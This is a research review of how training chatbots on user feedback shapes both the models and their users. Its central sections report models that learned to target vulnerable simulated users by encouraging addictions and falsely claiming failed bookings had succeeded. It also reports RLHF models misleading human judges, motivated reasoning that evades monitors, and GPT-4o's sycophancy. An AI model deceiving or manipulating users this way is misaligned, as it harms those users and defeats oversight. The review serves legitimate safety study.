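Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, provide the best evidence on how much the mix of users matters. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for up to six months in 2024 and compared their conversations with a daily sample of all conversations. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months so that they would follow mostly new users.

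Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of this shift came from newcomers who behaved differently from the start, rather than from people learning to use the chatbot for harder work. Individuals changed very little, and where they did change, the population-wide change was about three times as large.

This makes a change in the mix of users a serious rival explanation for the drops in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones, and that much of WildChat's later data came from automated use. Qiu and colleagues had filtered out many automated messages, but an unusual and changing group of users would still affect their totals. The Copilot study doesn't settle the question, because it measured tasks, subjects and sentence length, not moral or political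 ideas. Changes in opposite directions could also have canceled out in its averages.

Individual Copilot users did narrow in one respect. Between the first and last quarters of their active days, the number of different kinds of task and subject they brought to the chatbot fell by about 10–30%. Light and moderate WildChat users instead broadened their range.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and separated what people asked for from how they worded it. Users kept bringing new tasks, but within about five conversations they settled into two to four ways of phrasing their requests. Shuffling the order of each person's conversations removed this narrowing. Different users showed no sign of converging on the same phrasing.

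Zhu and colleagues measured similarity by converting text into vectors and comparing their directions. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) names a problem with such measures in its title. If people's requests get shorter as they get used to the system, the change in length may explain some of the apparent narrowing.

They also looked at 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that their phrasing differed more from their recent habits after the switch. They interpret this as renewed exploration, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new models quickly narrow what people write. But the result would be the same if people had swapped one fixed habit for another, and their phrasing is weak evidence of their moral or political views.

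Evidence about finished writing is also mixed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites studies in which people who wrote with a language model produced more similar texts, even when they used models from different companies. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) looked for this effect in 44 years of papers from a major conference on human–computer interaction, and found that vocabulary had become more varied since language models arrived. It suggests that this is because researchers adopt the tools unevenly and edit the output, so published papers need not be as similar to each other as raw model texts are.

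*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over repeated conversations and measured whether their judgments of a chatbot changed with use, which none of these other studies did. In every version of the experiment, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. They may have learned how to get better answers from it, or just become fond of it. Either way, a developer who saw ratings rise among long-term users could mistake their growing familiarity for an improvement in the model.

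## Language models that learned to target vulnerable simulated users

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test what a chatbot would learn if its developer trained it on its own users' ratings, which logs of chatbot use can't show. They looked for feedback gaming, which means getting positive feedback in ways that don't serve the person giving it. They call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means.

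The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. At first the model behaved well in nearly all of the tests. After a few rounds of training on simulated ratings, it encouraged addictions and lied about bookings. When only 2% of the simulated users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the model learned to recognize them and still treated the other 98% properly.

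### The training loop

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote the opening situations in advance. There were about 130,000 of them, and no training run used the same one twice.
2. A language model playing the user rates each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers count the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discard the rest. Out of 160 conversations, this leaves 10 positive and 10 negative examples.
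4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusts the chatbot so that messages like the positive examples become more likely and messages like the negative ones become less likely.

The updated chatbot then talks to new users, and the process repeats until ratings stop rising.

KTO trains on individual answers labeled good or bad, which is what a thumbs-up button provides, while many other methods need a preference between two answers to the same question. KTO has no special way of searching for new strategies. The chatbot's answers vary at random, so a few are slightly more agreeable than the rest. If those get the best ratings, the next version is more agreeable on average, and its most agreeable answers are more agreeable than any before. The outcome doesn't seem to depend on KTO, since a method that only imitated the best conversations had similar results in early experiments, though it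 learned more slowly and less reliably.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking | To encourage the habit and stop mentioning its consequences |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure |
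| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Prefers answers that match their politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Therapy talk and political questions involved a single reply from the chatbot, while the other two settings had two turns.

In booking assistance, the chatbot falsely reported that bookings had gone through. It also sometimes cast doubt on whether the user should make the trip, or asked for more details as if it hadn't tried to book yet.

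These habits carried over to topics left out of training, and sometimes to other settings. A chatbot trained only on action advice also lied consistently about bookings. It had apparently learned something broader than a few phrases that one kind of user liked.

### Exploiting a weakness or changing a person

In most of these settings, the chatbot exploits a weakness the user already has. In the therapy-talk setting, for example, the model playing the user is instructed to want approval for overspending, and nothing the chatbot writes can change that instruction. The same is true of the user who wants political agreement and the user who wants to book a ticket. These results therefore show that the chatbot learns what its evaluators reward, but not that it would change what they want.

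Williams and colleagues chose the word "gaming" for this reason. They thought an older term, "feedback tampering", suggested a deeper and more lasting change in the user, such as a change in preferences or values.

Action advice comes closer to that. The user starts out undecided. After the chatbot's first message, a language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation decides by chance whether they do. The user's next message reports what they did and how it felt. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the chatbot's next message more highly. The conversation's score averages both messages' ratings, so training rewards a first message that puts the user in a better mood to judge the second.

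That is a form of evaluator-shaping, and it was part of the chatbot's learning. But it works through the user's behavior and mood rather than a lasting change in their values. The researchers also wrote the pleasant experience into the simulation and acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

### Finding two users in a hundred

The first experiments assumed that every simulated user could be manipulated into giving good feedback. That is fair for booking assistance, where no user can see the tool fail, but much less so for therapy talk, because many people who ask for help would rather hear a difficult truth than get approval for a habit they regret.

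The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others in therapy conversations. The chatbot received notes on each user, much like a commercial chatbot's memory feature. The notes implied that gameable users depended on the chatbot or were easily convinced by it, and that the others were independent. The two groups also rated the chatbot differently. In conversations about overspending, for instance, gameable users wanted it to affirm their decision, while the others wanted it to tell them not to spend the money.

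Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It treated gameable users almost as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share of users.

A simple example shows why ratings favor this. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 8 and caution 4, while other users rate caution 8 and encouragement 3. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

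- **Caution for everyone:** $0.02 \times 4 + 0.98 \times 8 = 7.92$
- **Encouragement for everyone:** $0.02 \times 8 + 0.98 \times 3 = 3.10$
- **Encouragement for gameable users only:** $0.02 \times 8 + 0.98 \times 8 = 8.00$

Targeting scores only 0.08 points higher, but KTO trains on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. Among 160 conversations, about three would be with gameable users. If the selection step ranks conversations with both kinds of user together, and the three gameable users rate cautious advice 4, all three conversations could be among the ten lowest-rated. Then 2% of users would supply nearly a third of the negative examples, which may help explain why they had so much influence.

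Averaging across all users also hides the problem. If 2% of users are gameable, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 90% of them and 1% of other users, the overall rate is 2.8%. The rate would be 1% in a test that included no gameable users.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' LessWrong forum post about the study, argues that the number of conversations with gameable users may matter more than their share of the total. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training text. Similarly, 2% of ten million rated conversations would be 200,000 examples, which is probably plenty to learn from.

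The targeting also helps rule out the explanation that repeated training simply eroded the model's earlier safety training. Such erosion can happen without gameable feedback. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own answers with comments from a simulated user who praised its refusals, and its compliance with harmful requests still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. General erosion of that kind would also have changed how Williams and colleagues' model treated independent users.

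### How clear the signs have to be

Telling a chatbot that someone is gullible comes close to telling it that the person is gameable. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other ways to distinguish the two kinds of user, this time with half of the users gameable:

- **Clear opening messages.** With no notes, but with a first message that made the user's type fairly obvious, the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than before.
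- **Ambiguous opening messages.** The chatbot struggled to tell users apart when it had one turn, but had no trouble with two.
- **Identical opening situations.** The chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation alone. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
- **Favorite color.** The notes implied that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned this faster than it had learned from notes about gullibility.

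The color result shows that the sign doesn't have to be related to vulnerability, as long as it predicts which users reward which answers. The researchers suggest that explicitly describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first, so it takes longer to learn that harmful answers are rewarded.

These extra tests are less worrying for small minorities than they look. With the ratings in the example above, encouragement gains 4 points from a gameable user and loses 5 from anyone else. If $p$ is the probability that a user is gameable, encouragement pays when

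$$4p > 5(1-p)$$

so $p$ has to be above about 56%. When half of all users are gameable, a sign needs to be only 1.25 times as common among gameable users as among others to justify the risk. When 2% are gameable, it has to be about 61 times as common. A note that someone treats the chatbot's word as absolute truth might pass that test, but a slightly needy tone would not.

The 2% result therefore depends on clear signs that a user is vulnerable. But a real chatbot could collect a lot of evidence about someone who has used it daily for a year. The researchers say they used the notes partly as a stand-in for what a model could learn over very long conversations.

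### Personalization and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a model's input contains a trigger. Security researchers usually worry about backdoors that attackers plant, but here ordinary training on ratings produced something very similar, with the user's character as the trigger. When the chatbot had no notes about a user who asked whether to try an illegal drug, it advised strongly against it. Adding two lines about the user's dependence on the chatbot reversed the advice.

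Williams and colleagues argue that harmful personalization can look exactly like a backdoor. A tutoring chatbot might learn from ratings to give shorter explanations to people who like them, and a therapy chatbot might learn the same way to encourage gambling in people who want encouragement. Examining how they learned won't show which one is harmful, because that depends on whether the different treatment serves the user.

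Paid annotators are harder to exploit because a model usually knows nothing about the one who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) warned that any information a model has about particular users or annotators lets it exploit their individual weaknesses. Weaknesses that everyone shares, such as not being able to see what a booking tool did, can't be hidden from the model because they show up in everyone's feedback.

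Users could also plant a backdoor, deliberately or by accident, by rewarding harmful answers that later appear only for people with their profile. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrates a related attack whose effects aren't limited to one kind of user. A small amount of malicious feedback from users with no special access was enough to make a model include incorrect information in its answers. Developers could find such a falsehood by asking the model about it, but to find a targeted behavior they would also need to include the trigger.

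### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues expected simple precautions to prevent most of this. The first was to keep training the chatbot on safe behavior. In each round, as much as 75% of the training data came from two public datasets of better and worse answers. Harm fell slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy conversations. One likely reason is that the added examples had little in common with those conversations, so the chatbot could learn both the safe and the harmful behavior.

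The second precaution was to filter the feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and vetoed those in which the chatbot had behaved badly, whatever rating the user gave. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general question about whether the chatbot's behavior was harmful
- the same judgment guided by a long list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
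- a general question again, but with vetoed conversations used as negative examples instead of thrown away

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best everywhere, and combining them didn't add up their benefits.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, and it learned to steer users away from booking instead. In Carroll's example, a user wanted tickets to an international film festival, and the chatbot replied that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. Users would probably have discovered a false booking eventually, but they might never notice that a chatbot had talked them out of making a booking.

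The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, could see the failed tool call, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to measure steering, with a question written specifically to detect it. The model could therefore recognize steering from a description, but it often missed it when judging more generally whether the chatbot had done something wrong.

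Filtering failed in a different way in therapy talk and political questions. The judge removed most of the bad conversations and left nothing worse than borderline ones, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. For example, the judge might let through a neutral reply, a sympathetic one and a mildly approving one, and gameable users might rate each higher than the last. None of the three is harmful, but the chatbot learns from them that more approval is better, and it can then produce the strong approval that the judge removed.

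If that is what happened, the lesson applies well beyond this experiment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* points out that removing every harmful example might not be enough. Developers would also have to ensure that slightly worse answers don't consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones, which is much harder to check.

Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because each new filter removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive in place. After the talk, an audience member asked about detecting gameable users and excluding their conversations from training. Carroll saw something interesting in the idea, because the trained model's reasoning sometimes identified what made a user gameable. It might work for therapy talk but would do nothing for booking assistance, where all users are in the same position.

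### What the benchmarks missed

The researchers also ran the trained models on three public tests. The first checks whether a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of math become warmer when the user likes the work or wrote it. The third has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each, and measures how toxic the completions are.

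Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. With 2% gameable users in therapy talk, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. Training on action advice lowered measured sycophancy even though harmful behavior increased. Adding safety data improved the therapy-talk model's scores without making it less harmful, so a developer who relied on these tests might have thought the problem was solved.

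The tests contain no information about who is asking, so they don't include the trigger. When a commenter on the LessWrong post suggested adding it, one of the researchers guessed that the models would look much more sycophantic and toxic. The researcher also thought companies could afford to run such tests regularly on each user's stored memory, though the tests would probably miss some harm, as the filters did. Outside evaluators usually have no access to that memory or to the conversations a company trained on, so the company itself would have to do much of this checking.

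Williams and colleagues called for tests designed to detect feedback gaming. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) partly meets this need by studying conversations about public policy, finance and health between models and real people in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. These tests can detect manipulation that works on people in general, but finding a behavior aimed at 2% of users would still require participants or prompts that trigger it.

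### Reasoning that justified the advice

The researchers also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, which it hadn't done in training. For the same user with the same problem, the reasoning changed with the character traits in the notes. It contained a plan to help the user avoid a relapse when the notes listed independent traits, but a plan to justify a relapse when they listed gameable ones.

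The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. To test how far this went, the researchers wrote notes saying that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. Only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. Some of the others dismissed the doctors, and at least one misread the notes as saying that the user would die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit of arguing for what one already wants to do. Howe and Carroll (*The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, 2025) found the same pattern in the same base model on several other tasks, and showed that such reasoning can lead a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise reject.

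The reasoning traces don't prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate people, even though it openly mentions exploiting a user's weaknesses in a few of them. The researchers read a selection of examples rather than counting them systematically, and they prompted the model to keep looking for deeper motives. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what produces its answer. The traces do show that asking this chatbot to think first almost never stopped the harmful advice.

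### How much depends on the simulation

No real person rated any of these conversations. The researchers wrote susceptibility into the prompts, quite heavily for booking assistance. The simulated user's instructions said that the user disliked errors. The chatbot's instructions said that users couldn't see error messages and would know about an error only if the chatbot mentioned it. But they also told the chatbot not to give ticket details without a successful tool call, so the lying it learned violated its instructions.

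The ratings were also unusually informative. A simulated user rated every message on a fine scale, and the researchers converted the highest and lowest ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They did this because the models simulating users were bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. Real feedback is much sparser, as it was for Meta's chatbot, and the people who rate messages may differ from those who don't.

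Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what behavior can emerge, not how often it does. The targeting result suggests that harmful answers could emerge even if only a small minority of real users reward them. Such a minority plausibly exists, because people like validation, they often rate an answer long before its consequences appear, and some may try to make a chatbot misbehave. This is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't so gullible, but it is weaker on whether real gameable users give enough ratings, and stand out clearly enough, for a chatbot to learn to identify them.

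An experiment on real users would be expensive and, for topics like addiction, hard to justify ethically. The researchers point instead to a study in which training on human ratings made models better at misleading paid raters. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That should make companies cautious, but a handful of cases can't show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

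The conversations were also short, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, influence is rewarded only over a longer horizon. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns in exploratory runs, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method, which seems reasonable given the instability. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow influence over weeks of conversation, where a chatbot would have the most opportunity to change what someone wants.

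### Larger models and a different training method

Harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The researchers spent less effort tuning these models' training, so they regard the results as a lower bound.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied model size more systematically in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three settings (therapy talk, action advice and political questions) so that half the users in each were gameable, then trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated gameable users than other users.

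Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk, but more in action advice and political questions. The rank correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84 for therapy talk, +0.81 for action advice and +0.72 for political questions.

This is puzzling because in both therapy talk and action advice, a chatbot responds to a user who is considering something harmful. But in therapy talk, the chatbot's instructions cast it as a therapist and explicitly describe the gameable user's vulnerability. In action advice, the chatbot is a friendly assistant, and gameable users differ only in that their messages seek validation. Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice one feature at a time. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to break the link between size and exploitation. Once they had also added explicit notes on vulnerability and removed the difference in writing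 style, the results came close to those in therapy talk.

They conclude that larger models respond more carefully to explicit warning signs but are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle ones. This fits the favorite-color experiment, in which the chatbot learned to exploit people faster when nothing in the notes called them gullible. The finding is worrying for real products, where vulnerable users are seldom identified as vulnerable.

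In therapy talk, resistance to learning this targeting seems to come from safety training rather than model size. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Targeting can also appear late in training. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no sign of it for the first half of training, then came to target gameable users more than two smaller models from the same family did.

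Eshuijs and colleagues ran seven safety benchmarks on models before training, but most didn't predict which models would learn to exploit users. The main exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted exploitation very well in action advice (a correlation of −0.87, where higher scores mean less sycophancy) but not in therapy talk. This is more encouraging than the result from Williams and colleagues, though they ran benchmarks after training, to detect what models had already learned.

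The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues used KTO to train on the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a single harmful reply that pleased a gameable user could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comparing five replies to the same prompt and reinforcing the better ones. If a safety-trained model almost never writes a harmful reply, the five will rarely include one to reinforce. Their runs were also short, at 3,000 replies each, so a behavior that initially occurred in one reply in a thousand would be expected to appear about three times. A company training on millions of conversations would give rare behaviors many more chances to appear and be rated well.

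## Language models that misled or pleased real evaluators

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on ratings from simulated users. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had real people judge a model's work from before and after RLHF, to see whether the training made the model better at its task or only better at seeming right.

They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it writes a program to solve a problem.

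For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. A pilot study had found that people mostly check code with two or three simple tests, so for the programming task the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

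The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
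| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's code, so the judges weren't being lazy.

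When it defended a wrong answer, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests. Some of its faulty programs passed every test a judge wrote.

The judges probably didn't change, although Wen and colleagues describe this as weakening people's ability to evaluate. The same people judged both versions without knowing which was which, and they did worse on the trained one because its mistakes were harder to spot. They had false beliefs about particular answers, much like the simulated users who thought they had a ticket. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they would judge the original model's answers differently afterward.

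### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training setup made this result much more likely. (Carroll also worked on the study with simulated users, and the three accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.)

They examined the code for the reading task and found that training had cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so being persuasive was almost the only way to earn more reward.

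Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward version with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen's team said the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is a reasonable description of some hard tasks, but the original paper presents its setup as standard practice and doesn't mention the missing passages.

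The rerun covered only one of the three setups and used no human judges. The corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and those wrong answers could be more convincing than before, even though there were fewer of them. The problems were also milder in programming, where training cut off roughly a third of the prompts. (A tight limit on the length of programs may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read.)

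The original result is therefore good evidence that RLHF can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. It is much weaker evidence that this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between paid annotators and users. They think feedback from users, rather than annotators, has already taught products to mislead people.

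### A companion app that selected for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behavior to make them stay longer.

The chatbot's weights stayed fixed. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a separate reward model picked one to send. The reward model was trained on earlier conversations to predict whether the user would keep talking, whether they would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, or both.

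The company compared these three versions with an unassisted chatbot, giving each to a separate group of new users for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative and have a margin of about 4.5 points either way. If 10 of every 100 people would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% increase means 13 would be.

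The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. The reward model used only what users did immediately after a reply. Selecting replies on that basis was enough to change how many people were still using the app, and so supplying feedback, a month later. The process therefore selected users, even if no individual's tastes changed.

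Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement. People may have come back because the stories were better, out of habit, or because they had become attached to a character. Each group also used the same version of the chatbot throughout, so the test can't separate a lasting change in people from the continuing appeal of better replies. Moving everyone to the same chatbot after a month would have helped separate the two, as a similar switch did in Google's test of search ads.

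The company had not yet closed the loop. Its researchers planned to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model repeatedly on the latest conversations, which would increasingly have come from the people whom earlier versions had kept. (The paper seems to be an unfinished draft, with an X in place of some figures, so its smaller results deserve some caution.)

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

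The best-documented case in a major product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

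Adding one signal can weaken another without altering it. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on user feedback. If $w$ is the share of the total reward that comes from user feedback, the agreeable answer wins when

$$0.5w > 0.3(1-w)$$

so $w$ has to be above 0.375. Below that, training favors candor, and a modest increase in $w$ can reverse this. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

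The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

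The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Training had just rewarded the model for some of the same reactions, so a model that pleased people too much would pass more easily than one that didn't. User feedback therefore favored the sycophantic model both in training and in the decision to release it.

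OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI's account leaves open

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It doesn't report results from training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that signal mattered. OpenAI suspects that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

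*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that there were also signs of trouble before the update. In March, OpenAI's leaders received a surge of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A reward added in late April can't explain those conversations. Earlier training on user feedback might, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of shaping its models.

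The account doesn't show that users changed, either. The new version was available for less than a week, and people presumably liked agreement before they saw it. OpenAI learned that a model can get good ratings and still strike many people as objectionable. One possible reason is that flattery is pleasant at first but becomes irritating with repetition. OpenAI hinted at this in its first statement, when it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Another possible reason is that the people who pressed thumbs-up weren't the ones who complained.

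OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This could be because new kinds of people had joined, existing users had come to trust it, or the models had become better at such conversations. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between these explanations in its account.

### The protests over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored the model for paying users. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also promised substantial notice before removing the model again.

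The dispute continued while the model was available. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, recounts that in September OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a model other than the one the user had picked. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it carried out the removal. Software developers could still access some versions directly, but OpenAI currently plans to end access to the last two standard versions on January 14, 2027.

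The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after the model's removal. A 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, describes an October proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, so that supporters could keep it without the company having to run it.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025 to find out what the protesters wanted. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many also objected to losing the choice of model. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts up to March 2026 contains a similar mix of personal attachment, doubts about the replacement and complaints about how OpenAI made its decisions.

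The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, fewer than one per million of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025. These users cared enough to post, and Lai warns that they may not represent everyone else, and that people may exaggerate grief or anger for an audience.

OpenAI's usage figure has the opposite problem. The company justified the final removal of GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) puts at about 100,000 people. But OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of those users couldn't have chosen it. Paying users had to pick it over a newer default, so those who still did were unusually fond of it.

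### Did GPT-4o create its own defenders?

An OpenAI researcher known as Roon argued that the protests against GPT-4o's removal were evidence of a problem. As VentureBeat describes the argument, the model pleased its users so well that some of them campaigned to keep it. This explanation does not require that the model was trying to survive. Training favored answers that people found supportive, and some of those people became attached to the model.

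Users attached to GPT-4o got OpenAI to restore it, and OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A small, self-selected group therefore influenced how the company built models for everyone, through public protest as well as any buttons they pressed in the app.

It's much less clear that GPT-4o changed what these people wanted. Some may have been looking for a warm companion all along and found one in GPT-4o. Others may have disliked having to adapt their work to a new model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that even users without delusions can form strong bonds with a chatbot, but such a bond doesn't show that the user's preferences have changed.

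Some of the anger over GPT-4o was probably the ordinary dislike of losing something familiar, since people also protest when companies change products that never flattered them. Lai compares the GPT-4o campaign to earlier revolts over changes to Reddit and Twitter. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, November 2026) reports similar complaints about the retirement of that much later model, whose fans considered its replacement inferior.

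Many protesters called the newer models cold or robotic, but that description may not be accurate either. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 comparison of GPT model generations, tested the complaint and concluded that empathy had not changed. If so, the protesters may have been reacting to some other difference, or judging the new models by a standard that GPT-4o had set. The second would be evaluator-shaping, but posts written after GPT-4o's removal can't establish it. That would take a trial that measured how people judged chatbots before and after using one.

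### What OpenAI has said since about learning from users

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on user feedback, and it defended thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chai's results offer some support for this. Choosing replies that were likely to get at least two or three stars out of four made conversations about 9–10% longer, while aiming for four stars had no clear effect. Bad ratings may therefore be more informative than good ones. But they can also teach a model the wrong lesson, as they did when Williams and colleagues' simulated users gave a chatbot bad ratings for admitting that a booking had failed.

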